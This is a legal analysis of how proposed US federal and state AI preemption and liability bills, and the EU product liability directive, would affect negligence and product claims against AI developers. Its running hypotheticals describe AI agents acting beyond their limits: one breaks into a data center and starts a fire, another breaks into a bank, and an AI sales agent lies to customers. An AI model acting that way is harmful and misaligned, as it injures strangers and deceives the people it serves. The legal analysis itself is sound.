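The Medicare and health-plan clauses were written long before insurers used AI. Since 2025, members of Congress have been drafting preemption clauses specifically for AI. These clauses mainly target state statutes such as California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Whether they would also block an ordinary negligence suit often depends on a few words in the clause.

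The proposed federal laws can be compared by how each would affect a simple suit, in which a homeowner sues a developer for carelessly testing an AI assistant that burned the house down. The economic loss rule does not bar that claim, but preemption could.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on the homeowner's suit |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium (2025) | Struck by the Senate | Disputed |
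| Executive order (December 2025) | Signed, but not a statute | None |
| White House framework (March 2026) | Recommendation to Congress | Probably none |
| Senator Blackburn's draft (March 2026) | Discussion draft | Expressly preserved |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act | Probably survives |
| FRONTIER Act, first version (July 2026) | In committee; one sponsor has revised it | Survives |
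| Senate negotiators' draft (September 2026) | No published text | Unknown |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Anthropic is rewriting part of it | Probably survives |
| Revised FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Not law | Survives, unless federal approval preempts it by implication |

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The version that opponents reprinted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The opponents argued that this would end suits over fraud, misdiagnosis and wrongful death, because the US Supreme Court interprets "regulating" to include common-law and product liability claims.

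That reading has support in *Kurns*, the case about asbestos in locomotives, where the Court relied on the idea that a damages award can regulate conduct as effectively as a statute. But the moratorium covered only a "law or regulation" that regulates AI, and in *Sprietsma*, the boat propeller case, the Court read almost the same phrase to mean statutes and regulations, not tort claims.

*Sprietsma* supports the homeowner less than it seems to. The moratorium used "any" where the boat-safety statute used "a," a word to which the Court gave weight, and it lacked that statute's plain savings clause for common-law liability. A line between common law and enacted law also works badly for torts, because California's general duty of care is in its Civil Code and wrongful-death claims rest on statutes in every state. Under that line, the homeowner might have kept a claim while the family of someone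 who died in the same fire lost theirs.

The moratorium's exceptions were no clearer. One let a state keep a law imposing "civil liability" on AI if the law was generally applicable and treated AI the same as other systems that "provide comparable functions". By mentioning civil liability, the drafters implied that the moratorium would otherwise cover it. A supporter could argue that negligence law fits the exception because it treats all software alike. The opponents argued that AI will mostly replace people, not comparable software, so there would be nothing to compare it with. That objection is strong for a chatbot that acts as a therapist, but weak for a smart-home assistant, since ordinary thermostats and timers do much the same job.

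The drafters had also joined the four exceptions with "and", so under a literal reading a state law had to satisfy all four to be exempt. One of them required that the law's primary purpose be to help people deploy AI, which is not the purpose of negligence law. A judge might have refused to read the list that way, but developers would have raised the argument in case after case. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium.

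### The executive order and the White House framework

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and called for a single national framework.

The order alone cannot displace tort law. Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state law, and a president's instructions to federal officials are none of these. An agency's regulation can defeat a tort claim, as the airbag rule did in *Geier*, but only because Congress gave the agency power to make it. An agency's opinion that state suits interfere with its work has much less effect. Before *Wyeth*, the FDA had announced that claims like Diana Levine's conflicted with its drug-labeling decisions, but the Court declined to defer to that announcement.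 The Justice Department's task force likewise has to rely on existing federal law, and a developer could not get the homeowner's suit dismissed by citing the order.

The order also called for draft legislation, and the White House published its recommendations on March 20, 2026. Under these recommendations, Congress would override state laws that burden AI development, but states could still enforce generally applicable laws, including laws against fraud. States could not penalize a developer for a third party's unlawful use of its model.

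That last recommendation matters most for tort law. A penalty usually means a fine rather than compensation for a victim, so a judge could let negligence suits proceed if Congress enacted the word "penalize". If Congress wrote "hold liable" instead, the provision would end claims like the one against OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting, and claims by people whom a scammer cheated with a model's help. The homeowner's claim would be unaffected, because no third party acted unlawfully.

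### Senator Blackburn's draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had led the move to strike the moratorium, released her own draft the same week the White House released its framework. She presented it as a way to write the December order into law and called for "one federal rulebook for AI", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

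In some respects the draft would expose developers to more liability. It would require them to mitigate reasonably foreseeable harms under a negligence standard and would repeal Section 230 after a two-year transition, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. The draft would override state laws on how developers of the most powerful models manage catastrophic risk. But its savings clause preserves generally applicable law, expressly including the common law, so the homeowner's suit would survive, and the homeowner would not have to argue about what counts as a "law or regulation".

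### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override state laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*) for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The clause would bar states from passing or continuing to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model (The Daily Signal, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*).

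The word "specifically" in the draft Great American AI Act helps the homeowner a great deal. In *Riegel*, the balloon catheter case, the patient argued that general negligence law is not a device requirement because it applies to everything. Scalia answered that nothing in the statute limited it to rules written only for devices. The draft Act had the limit that the device statute lacked. It also avoided the word "requirement", on which both *Riegel* and the Roundup decision depended. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, by the law firm DLA Piper, likewise concluded that the draft would not preempt rules of "general applicability".

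The draft also left alone state laws on activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model, but that limit could have caused trouble for claims based on a new duty. If a state court adopted Ramakrishnan's proposed duty of care for developers whose models act as agents, a developer could argue that the duty specifically regulates development, since most of the care it requires comes before release. A plaintiff would do better to allege careless release, or careless monitoring afterward, than careless training.

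### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

The sponsors then narrowed the override. They introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act on July 23, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from enforcing any law or "other requirement" that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: public disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws Section 9 targets.

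The clause could apply to some lawsuits because courts usually read "requirement" to include tort duties. It would not apply to the homeowner's lawsuit, which concerns the developer's own testing, because that is not one of the three areas. Section 9 also preserves "generally applicable laws" that "do not target artificial intelligence developers".

A failure-to-warn claim after a disaster would be harder. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, including a cyberattack, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. If attackers used a model to shut down a hospital network, patients' families might argue that the developer should have told the public what its tests had revealed. But the bill's first area covers disclosure of test results about catastrophic risks, so the families would have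 to convince a judge that the duty to warn is old and general, not "new".

Lawyers disagree about what "generally applicable" means. In *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, Bullock (2025) found little case law that would help apply the phrase to AI, and he expects courts to reach different conclusions. His example of a hard case is Tennessee's ELVIS Act. It forbids copying an artist's voice with any technology, but legislators plainly passed it because of AI.

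Ordinary negligence law is very general, but a duty that judges create specifically for AI developers may not be. This matters most to people who lost only money. The economic loss rule usually defeats their claims under the general duty, so they most need a new duty, which is the kind a preemption clause is most likely to block. The July bill would preempt a new duty only if the duty concerned disclosure, auditing or reporting. A clause as broad as the moratorium might have preempted it whatever its subject.

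### Two drafts in the autumn

In September 2026, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, were negotiating another Senate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of an unsafe model and would override state AI laws, according to the report. The negotiators had not published the bill's text.

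The bill's effect on tort claims would depend on whether "state AI laws" includes the common law and whether injured people could enforce the federal duty themselves. If only officials could enforce it, and the bill displaced state claims on the same subject, victims could be owed a duty but have no right to sue over it. Patients in employee health plans are already in a similar position, since ERISA displaces many of their state claims without providing damages.

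In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft would preempt state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). In this respect it resembled the FRONTIER Act. But Anthropic's draft was also written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

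That provision would probably not affect the homeowner's suit, which seeks money rather than an order shutting the model down. It would matter to a plaintiff seeking an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that the provision would likely make it harder for a court to block or restrict the development of frontier models. A developer might also argue that a large enough damages award amounts to a suspension, because the developer would have to withdraw the model or risk paying again. That argument would stretch the provision, and a court could reject it by treating damages and suspension as different remedies. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and would change.

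### The position in December 2026

By early December, none of these proposals had become law, and the leading bills had moved away from preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would also make developers liable for some of their models' actions. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws. Obernolte had not formally signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act.

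All pending bills lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control Congress, which makes a broad override less likely but does not rule out a narrow one.

### The case for uniform rules

Supporters of preemption argue that a company cannot sensibly train one model under fifty sets of rules. If three states demand different safety reports about the same model, the developer pays for three reports and the public may be no safer. The strictest state might also set policy for the whole country, because building a separate model for each state would be expensive. Supporters add that catastrophic risks are a national concern.

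These are good reasons to preempt conflicting reporting rules, but weaker reasons to preempt negligence claims, because every state holds developers to roughly the same standard of reasonable care. State tort law does vary, as the differences between New York and New Jersey on economic loss show, but makers of cars, ladders and software already sell nationally despite that variation. Even some advocates of uniformity want to keep tort law. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) proposes a model statute that would pause state AI regulation for three years while aiming to "clarify and reinforce the common law".

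Supporters could reply that a jury can require something very specific. If one jury finds a developer careless for not filtering certain chemistry questions, and another finds it careless for refusing a doctor's legitimate question, the developer faces conflicting demands even though no legislature has acted. That is a real problem, though each verdict binds only the parties and the developer can appeal.

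Opponents mainly reply that Congress would remove state law before replacing it. Forty state attorneys general made this point about the moratorium, which included no federal rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, similarly objected that the July FRONTIER Act relied on a market of private safety assessors that would take years to develop, while its override of state law would begin immediately and never expire. The group also warned that courts might apply the override beyond catastrophic risk, to laws protecting patients and consumers.

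Opponents disagreed about how much preemption was too much. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the June draft "disastrous" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption meant it would do more harm than good as written. According to Rep. Lori Trahan, the group Public Knowledge opposed the bill at first but backed it once the sponsors narrowed its preemption.

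### Bills that would shield developers directly

Some bills would limit developers' liability without overriding state AI regulation in general. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect a developer from civil suits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its model to serve a client and the model errs. To qualify, the developer would have to publish information about how the model works and its limits. The protection would not cover recklessness or fraud.

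The RISE Act assumes that a professional can check a model's work and will answer for mistakes. A patient could still sue the doctor for malpractice. A client who lost money because of a lawyer's AI-drafted contract could sue the lawyer, since professionals' duties to their clients are an established exception to the economic loss rule. But a doctor who reasonably relied on a faulty model may not have been careless. The patient would then have no claim against the doctor, and the Act would block the claim against the developer even if the developer had tested the model carelessly.

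A state can take away tort claims without Congress. Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill, would protect developers of the most powerful models from liability for "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The developer would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or if it had not published safety reports.

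An ordinary negligence claim would therefore fail only after a very large disaster. If a developer's carelessness seriously injured 99 people, all could sue for ordinary negligence, but if it injured 100, none could. The bill's defenders can argue that a single verdict on that scale could bankrupt a company that had taken most precautions, but such disasters are also when victims most need compensation and carelessness does the most damage. SB 3444 would change only Illinois law, so people injured elsewhere could usually rely on their own state's law. Public reporting up to early December 2026 does not show either bill becoming law.

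### Could federal approval preempt by implication?

A bill with no preemption clause can still block state tort claims if enacted, and Adkins and colleagues urge Congress to consider that possibility. The issue is pressing for the MONITOR Act, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe as a full licensing regime in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

Suppose the Commerce Department reviews an AI agent under such a law and approves it. A few months later, the agent breaks into the data center and starts the fire that burns the three technicians. They sue the developer for releasing the agent without adequate safeguards. The economic loss rule does not bar their claim, so the developer argues that the approval does.

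#### The developer's argument

The developer would first cite *Riegel* and *Durnell*, in which the Court treated agency approvals of a catheter and a weedkiller label as federal requirements. It would argue that the Commerce Department had likewise judged the developer's AI agent safe enough to release.

But the statutes in both cases expressly barred additional state requirements. Without such a clause, the developer would have to prove a conflict between state and federal law, which it could try to do by analogy to the drug cases. If the developer could not change an approved model without the department's permission, it would be in the position of the generic drug makers in *Mensing*, because state law would require better safeguards that it could not add on its own. The technicians could not respond that the developer should have withdrawn the agent, because the Court rejected that argument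 in *Bartlett*.

The technicians might argue that the developer should have trained the agent differently before applying for approval, which no federal rule prevented. But in *Yates v. Ortho-McNeil-Janssen* (2015), a federal appeals court rejected a similar claim about a contraceptive patch. The court thought it too speculative to assume that the FDA would have approved a different design and that the plaintiff would then have used it. Not all judges accept this reasoning.

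The developer's remaining argument is that the department chose to allow the release. If officials approved the agent because hospitals and power companies needed it to find security flaws quickly, a verdict against the release would frustrate that choice, as a state duty to install airbags would have frustrated the DOT's plan in *Geier*.

#### The technicians' argument

The technicians' strongest precedent is *Wyeth*, in which the FDA's approval of a drug's label did not protect the manufacturer from state tort liability. The Court treated federal approval as a minimum, partly because a manufacturer knows more about its product than a regulator that must monitor thousands of drugs. That reasoning applies well to AI, since developers hold most of the evidence about their models.

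In *Silkwood*, a company's federal license to operate a nuclear plant did not determine what it owed to someone it contaminated with plutonium.

Preemption would depend largely on what the department had decided. The Court held in *Durnell* that the EPA had considered the risk John Durnell sued over. An AI regulator that screened for biological weapons and mass cyberattacks would have made no finding about whether a chatbot might encourage a teenager's suicide or an AI sales agent might lie to customers. Such claims would be more like Lora Lohr's pacemaker claim, which contradicted no specific federal decision.

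So the approval would be most likely to defeat claims about the dangers the regulator had studied. People injured in the kind of disaster the law was meant to prevent could have a harder time suing than the homeowner whose smart-home assistant started a fire. The technicians would fall somewhere in between. To defeat their claims, the developer would need to show that the department had examined the agent's tendency to break into other systems and had approved the agent with that risk in mind.

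Preemption also depends on whether the developer could add safeguards without permission. A drug maker cannot alter an approved pill overnight, but a software company can often block a dangerous type of request within hours. If the law let developers tighten a model freely and required approval only for new capabilities, the argument based on *Mensing* would fail, because the developer would be in Wyeth's position. Under such a statute, with no express preemption clause, the technicians should usually win. The developer would have a much better case if the law barred changes to each approved model.

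#### Powers to block are different from approval

A federal power to stop a model creates much less risk of preemption than a requirement to approve it. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary did nothing, the developer would have little basis for arguing preemption, because federal inaction did not preempt the suit over the boat propeller. Private organizations would assess the largest developers' safety practices, but those assessments would not be federal decisions about particular models.

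Developers might still cite one decision under the bill. The Secretary would have to lift an emergency order once the model no longer presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and explain why in writing. A developer sued later could present that explanation as a federal finding that the model was safe. The explanation should carry little weight on risks other than the one the Secretary considered, and a finding that catastrophe is not imminent does not establish that the developer was careful.

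#### How a savings clause could prevent the problem

The July bill's savings clause would not fully protect the technicians if a later Congress added an approval requirement. It begins "Nothing in this section", so it limits only the preemption clause in section 9, while an implied conflict would come from the rest of the Act. It also preserves a state's authority to enforce general laws but does not mention common-law claims. The car-safety statute did mention common-law liability, but conflict preemption still barred the claim in *Geier*.

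A stronger clause would state that neither the statute nor any approval under it preempts claims for damages under state common law or state statutes, and that approval sets a minimum standard. Congress could also let developers add safeguards without first seeking approval, which would remove the basis for the impossibility argument.

Developers can fairly object that a company could pay for a demanding review, disclose everything and follow every condition, and a jury might still find the release careless. Congress could give the review weight without granting immunity by keeping the rule, followed in most states, that a defendant's compliance with a safety regulation is evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive. The developer could then show the jury what the regulator had examined, and the technicians could show what it had missed.

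## Proposed statutes that would open the way to damages

A savings clause can only preserve claims that state law already allows. It would protect the technicians burned in the data-center fire, but it would do nothing for the 400 businesses that went offline, because most states would reject their negligence claims anyway. A statute that removed both bars for those businesses would need five features:

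1. a definition of harm that includes at least some financial loss with no physical injury behind it;
2. a duty to people who have no contract with the developer;
3. a private right of action, so that victims can sue without waiting for an official to act;
4. a limit on contract terms that waive or cap the developer's liability;
5. a savings clause that keeps state claims, including common-law claims, in force.

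The definition of harm matters even if a statute removes the need to prove negligence. In *East River*, the supertanker case, the Supreme Court applied the economic loss rule to strict liability as well as negligence. A judge could read the same rule into a statute that makes developers liable for "harm" without defining it.

A state legislature can enact everything on the list except the savings clause, since only Congress can decide that a federal law leaves state claims alone. Congress could also give victims a federal right to sue, which would not be preempted because preemption displaces only state law.

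### The CLAIM Act

The Trump administration has said it would rather rely on lawsuits than on new safety rules. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety depends on making AI's "creators" liable for what they build (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an AI agent acting on its own. Legal experts interviewed in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) doubted that existing law was strong enough and noted that few precedents settle who pays for a rogue agent's damage or how careful its developer has to be.

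On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, presented it as a way to hold developers accountable for harm caused by their agents. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. Stanciuc reported that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

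That is strict liability, a tougher standard than the one Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt. Victims would not have to litigate what the developer tested or knew. Whether it would help people who lost only money depends on how the final text defines harm. If the definition includes financial injury, a consumer cheated by an AI sales agent could sue the developer without proving carelessness or intent. If not, the developer would cite *East River*, and the Act would mainly help people like the technicians, who already have a claim in every state.

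Its effect on state law also depends on the final wording. A strict federal rule for harm by agents could coexist with state negligence law, but a developer could argue that Congress meant the federal rules to be complete and to replace state law on such harm. A short savings clause preserving state claims would settle the question.

### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) would treat AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill is partly modeled on a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts state bills. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the bill on September 29, 2025. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as cosponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk.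 The bill remains in the Judiciary Committee.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* defines harm as any of the following:

- "damage to property other than the covered product itself";
- physical injury, illness or death;
- "financial or reputational injury";
- mental anguish, emotional distress, or a distortion of someone's behavior that a reasonable person would find highly offensive;
- loss of a relative's companionship or services, or "other loss deriving from" any harm above.

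New Jersey's existing product liability statute has a nearly identical list but lacks the item on financial and reputational injury. Adding that item would remove the economic loss rule, because financial injury would be listed separately and a plaintiff would not have to connect it to bodily injury or property damage.

A plaintiff could win on four grounds. The first two are carelessness in the system's design and carelessness in its warnings. The third is breach of an express promise about the product. The fourth is strict liability for a system that was defective and "unreasonably dangerous" when the developer sold or distributed it, even if the developer took all possible care and had no contract with the plaintiff. Strict liability may be less useful for financial loss than it seems, because courts are used to asking whether a product is physically dangerous to people. A plaintiff could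 answer that a system is dangerous if it is likely to cause any of the listed harms. Claims of careless design usually require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, but not if the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

#### One word in section 301

The Act's main weakness for business victims is that they probably cannot sue under it. The list of plaintiffs in Section 301 includes the US Attorney General, state attorneys general, "an individual" and a class of individuals, but not companies. Elsewhere the Act defines "person" to include corporations, so a judge would probably conclude that the drafters used "individual" to mean a human being. The Supreme Court read the same word that way in 2012, when it held that only human beings could be sued under a federal statute on torture.

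A company could reply that the section on developers' liability is headed "harm to business or consumer" and that the bill's findings mention small businesses. Both are reasonable evidence of what the sponsors meant, but headings and findings rarely override a list in the operative text.

In the data-center example, most of the 400 offline businesses would be companies, which could not sue under the Act as written. The technicians could, and the data center could still sue for its own damage under state law, so the developer would pay roughly the same $20 million as it does under the majority rule. If section 301 let any "person" sue, the 400 businesses could claim their $150 million. Their customers and suppliers might claim the remaining $30 million, because the Act's only limit on remote financial losses is proximate cause. Changing that word could therefore make the bill broader than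 even Ramakrishnan proposes.

Individuals with financial losses would benefit much more. They include the user who lost her savings on a chatbot's advice about shares and, if an AI system caused the explosion, the factory workers who lost wages because someone else's machine exploded.

#### Contracts and state law

The Act would make unenforceable any term that waives a right or "unreasonably limits liability", in contracts between developers and deployers and in terms of use. Reasonable caps would remain enforceable, but the Act does not explain which caps are reasonable. The provision also covers limits on liability under state law, so a company like Delta, which could not sue under section 301, might still use it in state court to challenge a vendor's liability cap.

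Because the claim would be federal, it could also avoid some older preemption clauses. The Airline Deregulation Act, which ended the stranded passengers' suit against CrowdStrike, restricts states, not Congress. Julio del Rio is an individual, and his replacement flights and lost day of leave would be financial injuries. CrowdStrike would dispute that its software was an "artificial intelligence system", but the definition is broad enough to cover almost any program that uses algorithms to help make decisions. That breadth is a drawback of the bill, because a flaw in an ordinary scheduling program could expose its maker to strict liability for customers' financial losses.

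Section 304 would displace state law "only where State law conflicts with the provisions of this Act". It adds that nothing in the Act prevents a state from enforcing stronger protections that "align with the principles of harm prevention, accountability, and transparency". This avoids one flaw in the July FRONTIER Act's savings clause, which limits only a single section. But section 304 does not mention the common law, and a developer might argue that a state negligence rule is different from the Act, not stronger.

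The Act also addresses implied preemption by federal approval, at least for claims brought under it. A court could consider a developer's compliance with safety regulations, but compliance would not rule out a finding that the system was defective. The Act would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. Developers have good reason to object to this, since they could not have priced or insured a liability that did not exist when they released the model.

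Senator Blackburn's March 2026 draft has similar liability rules. Its list of harms includes financial harm, and it would make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. Its savings clause is better drafted than the other bill's because it names the common law.

### The SAFE AI Act and open-weight models

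The SAFE AI Act, a December 2026 discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

That wording fits the data-center break-in well, because nobody told the agent to override the cooling and the victims were strangers. It probably would not cover the victims of a scammer who uses a model to write fake investment pitches, because the scammer intends the result. It probably would not cover a user who loses money by following a chatbot's advice either, because a user is not a third party. As with the CLAIM Act, the victims of an outage would benefit only if the final text covers financial loss. The draft would not preempt stronger state laws.

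The rule would be hardest on developers of open-weight models, who publish a model's parameters so that anyone can download and run it. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, add a safeguard within hours, or withdraw the model, but it can do none of these things once the parameters are public. Suppose a stranger downloads such a model, trains away its safeguards, and gives it control of a trading account. The model then breaks into a bank, which nobody intended. The developer would have to insure against whatever any stranger might build with its models, or stop publishing them.

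An exemption for open-weight developers could leave victims with a legal claim but nobody to collect from, because the person who ran the model may be anonymous or unable to pay. A complete exemption would also be hard to justify because developers who publish a model knowing that others can easily remove its safeguards can foresee the risks.

The AI LEAD Act tries to divide responsibility between developers and deployers. A developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a deployer's "substantial modification" of the system, but a change counts only if the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it. Open-weight licenses usually authorize modification, so the defense would rarely help open-weight developers, who need it most. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, as a foreign company might be, the deployer could have to pay in its place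 and then seek reimbursement. That rule would give businesses a reason to check whose model they are using, but it could heavily burden a small firm that did nothing wrong.

A bill by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable, but only for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities, so the bill keeps a fault standard. If the bill's civil claim used the existing hacking law's definition of loss, it would cover the 400 offline businesses.

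### State bills that treat a model's act as a human's

According to Stanciuc, Weil has described conduct by AI agents that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Vicarious liability does not close this gap because a model has no legal duties, so it commits no legal wrong for which its developer could be liable. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares two solutions. Lawmakers could give AI agents real legal duties, or they could keep the law as it is and pretend, for liability purposes, that a human did what the agent did. The article favors real duties in some cases but accepts that the fiction is easier to enact, since nobody has to decide whether an AI system is a legal person.

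Legislators in Rhode Island and New York have proposed bills that use the fiction. Rhode Island's S 358, introduced in 2025, would make developers strictly liable to people harmed by a system they were not using, subject to certain defenses. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty is similar but would still require the plaintiff to prove that the developer was careless.

The fiction removes the economic loss rule for acts that would be intentional torts if a human did them, such as the AI sales agent's lies. It leaves the rule in place for honest mistakes, such as misreading a sensor. A bill meant to cover careless mistakes would have to expressly include financial loss. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues for making companies liable for both their systems' conduct and catastrophic risks.

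New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would classify chatbots as consumer products. Its sponsors introduced it on October 5, 2026, and it is before the Assembly Appropriations Committee. According to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026), providers would have a duty to ensure that using a chatbot "does not cause injury to a user" and could be liable even if they took all reasonable care. The bill follows a model drafted by three advocacy groups: the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay.

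This bill would simplify the case for parents of a teenager who died after talking to a chatbot, but it might not do the same for people with financial losses. The duty is to users, so an insurer like Nippon Life would have no claim. Calling a chatbot a product could also lead courts to apply the rest of product liability law, including the economic loss rule. Under New Jersey's existing statute, plaintiffs can recover for physical damage, injury, distress and losses that follow from them. A user who lost savings could recover only if "injury" in the new bill covers more than that.

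The same risk arises with a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks. The bill would designate the most advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Courts would consider human control, security and pre-release testing when deciding whether a model was defective. According to a one-page summary, the bill would void contracts between businesses that shift the developer's liability to someone else, and it would supplement existing state tort law. In a state that follows *Seely*, the truck case, the bar on recovering purely financial loss would therefore apply to claims under the bill unless the legislature removed it.

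A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm only. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and a developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own. One of the bill's proposed findings is that no single victim or deployer could absorb or insure such a loss. That is a good argument for making the developer pay, but it is unclear whether the developer could insure the loss either.

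Two enacted state laws do not help victims directly. California's SB 53 lets the state attorney general seek civil penalties from developers that break its transparency rules. It protects employees who report dangers but gives injured members of the public no right to sue. New York's RAISE Act also leaves enforcement to officials and expressly creates no private right of action. Both laws could still help a plaintiff who has a claim under some other law, because a developer's published safety plan is evidence of what it thought reasonable care required. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) concludes that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

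### Logue's no-fault scheme

Logue proposes a federal no-fault compensation statute for physical injuries, modeled on workers' compensation. An injured person would apply to an agency instead of suing and would receive benefits from a fixed schedule covering financial costs, such as medical bills, and losses such as pain. The statute would preempt every state tort claim for the harms it covered.

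His argument depends on two conditions besides the company's ability to prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The first is that consumers have little reason to avoid risky products, partly because health insurers do not charge more to people who use such products. The second is that the remaining injuries are scattered and insurable, so a company can include the cost of coverage in the product's price.

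Under this scheme, the burned technicians would be paid without proving that anyone was careless, probably years sooner than in a lawsuit. But they might receive less than a jury would award, and they could no longer take their claims to one. The scheme deliberately preempts those claims but provides a remedy in their place, so it is much easier to defend than the 2025 moratorium, which offered none. Its fairness would depend on the size of the scheduled benefits and on whether Congress updated them.

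Logue would not extend the scheme to financial and legal AI. If a thousand people follow an AI adviser into the stock market and the market falls, they all lose at once, and no insurer can spread that loss. A no-fault scheme would make the adviser cover its users' market losses. For these systems he would rely on existing tort and fiduciary law, including a heightened duty of care and strict liability for "execution failures", such as buying 10,000 shares when the user asked for 100.

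This distinction between market losses and errors is useful for any statute on financial harm. It does less for people who are not the adviser's clients. A fiduciary duty protects the investor who hired an AI adviser, but not the shop that lost sales when someone else's agent took a payment network offline. The shop would have to rely on existing tort law, where the economic loss rule applies.

### The European Union's directive

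The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and imposes liability without proof of carelessness. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself, to property used only for professional purposes, and to data the victim used for professional purposes.

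Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, if an AI agent deleted a family's photographs, the family could recover the cost of restoring them. American courts that follow the ruling on TJX's data breach would not treat those files as damaged property. If the agent deleted a company's customer records, the company could not recover under the directive, because only natural persons can claim. The directive's preamble also states that pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability, so a consumer cheated by an AI sales agent would be no better off under it than under *East River*.

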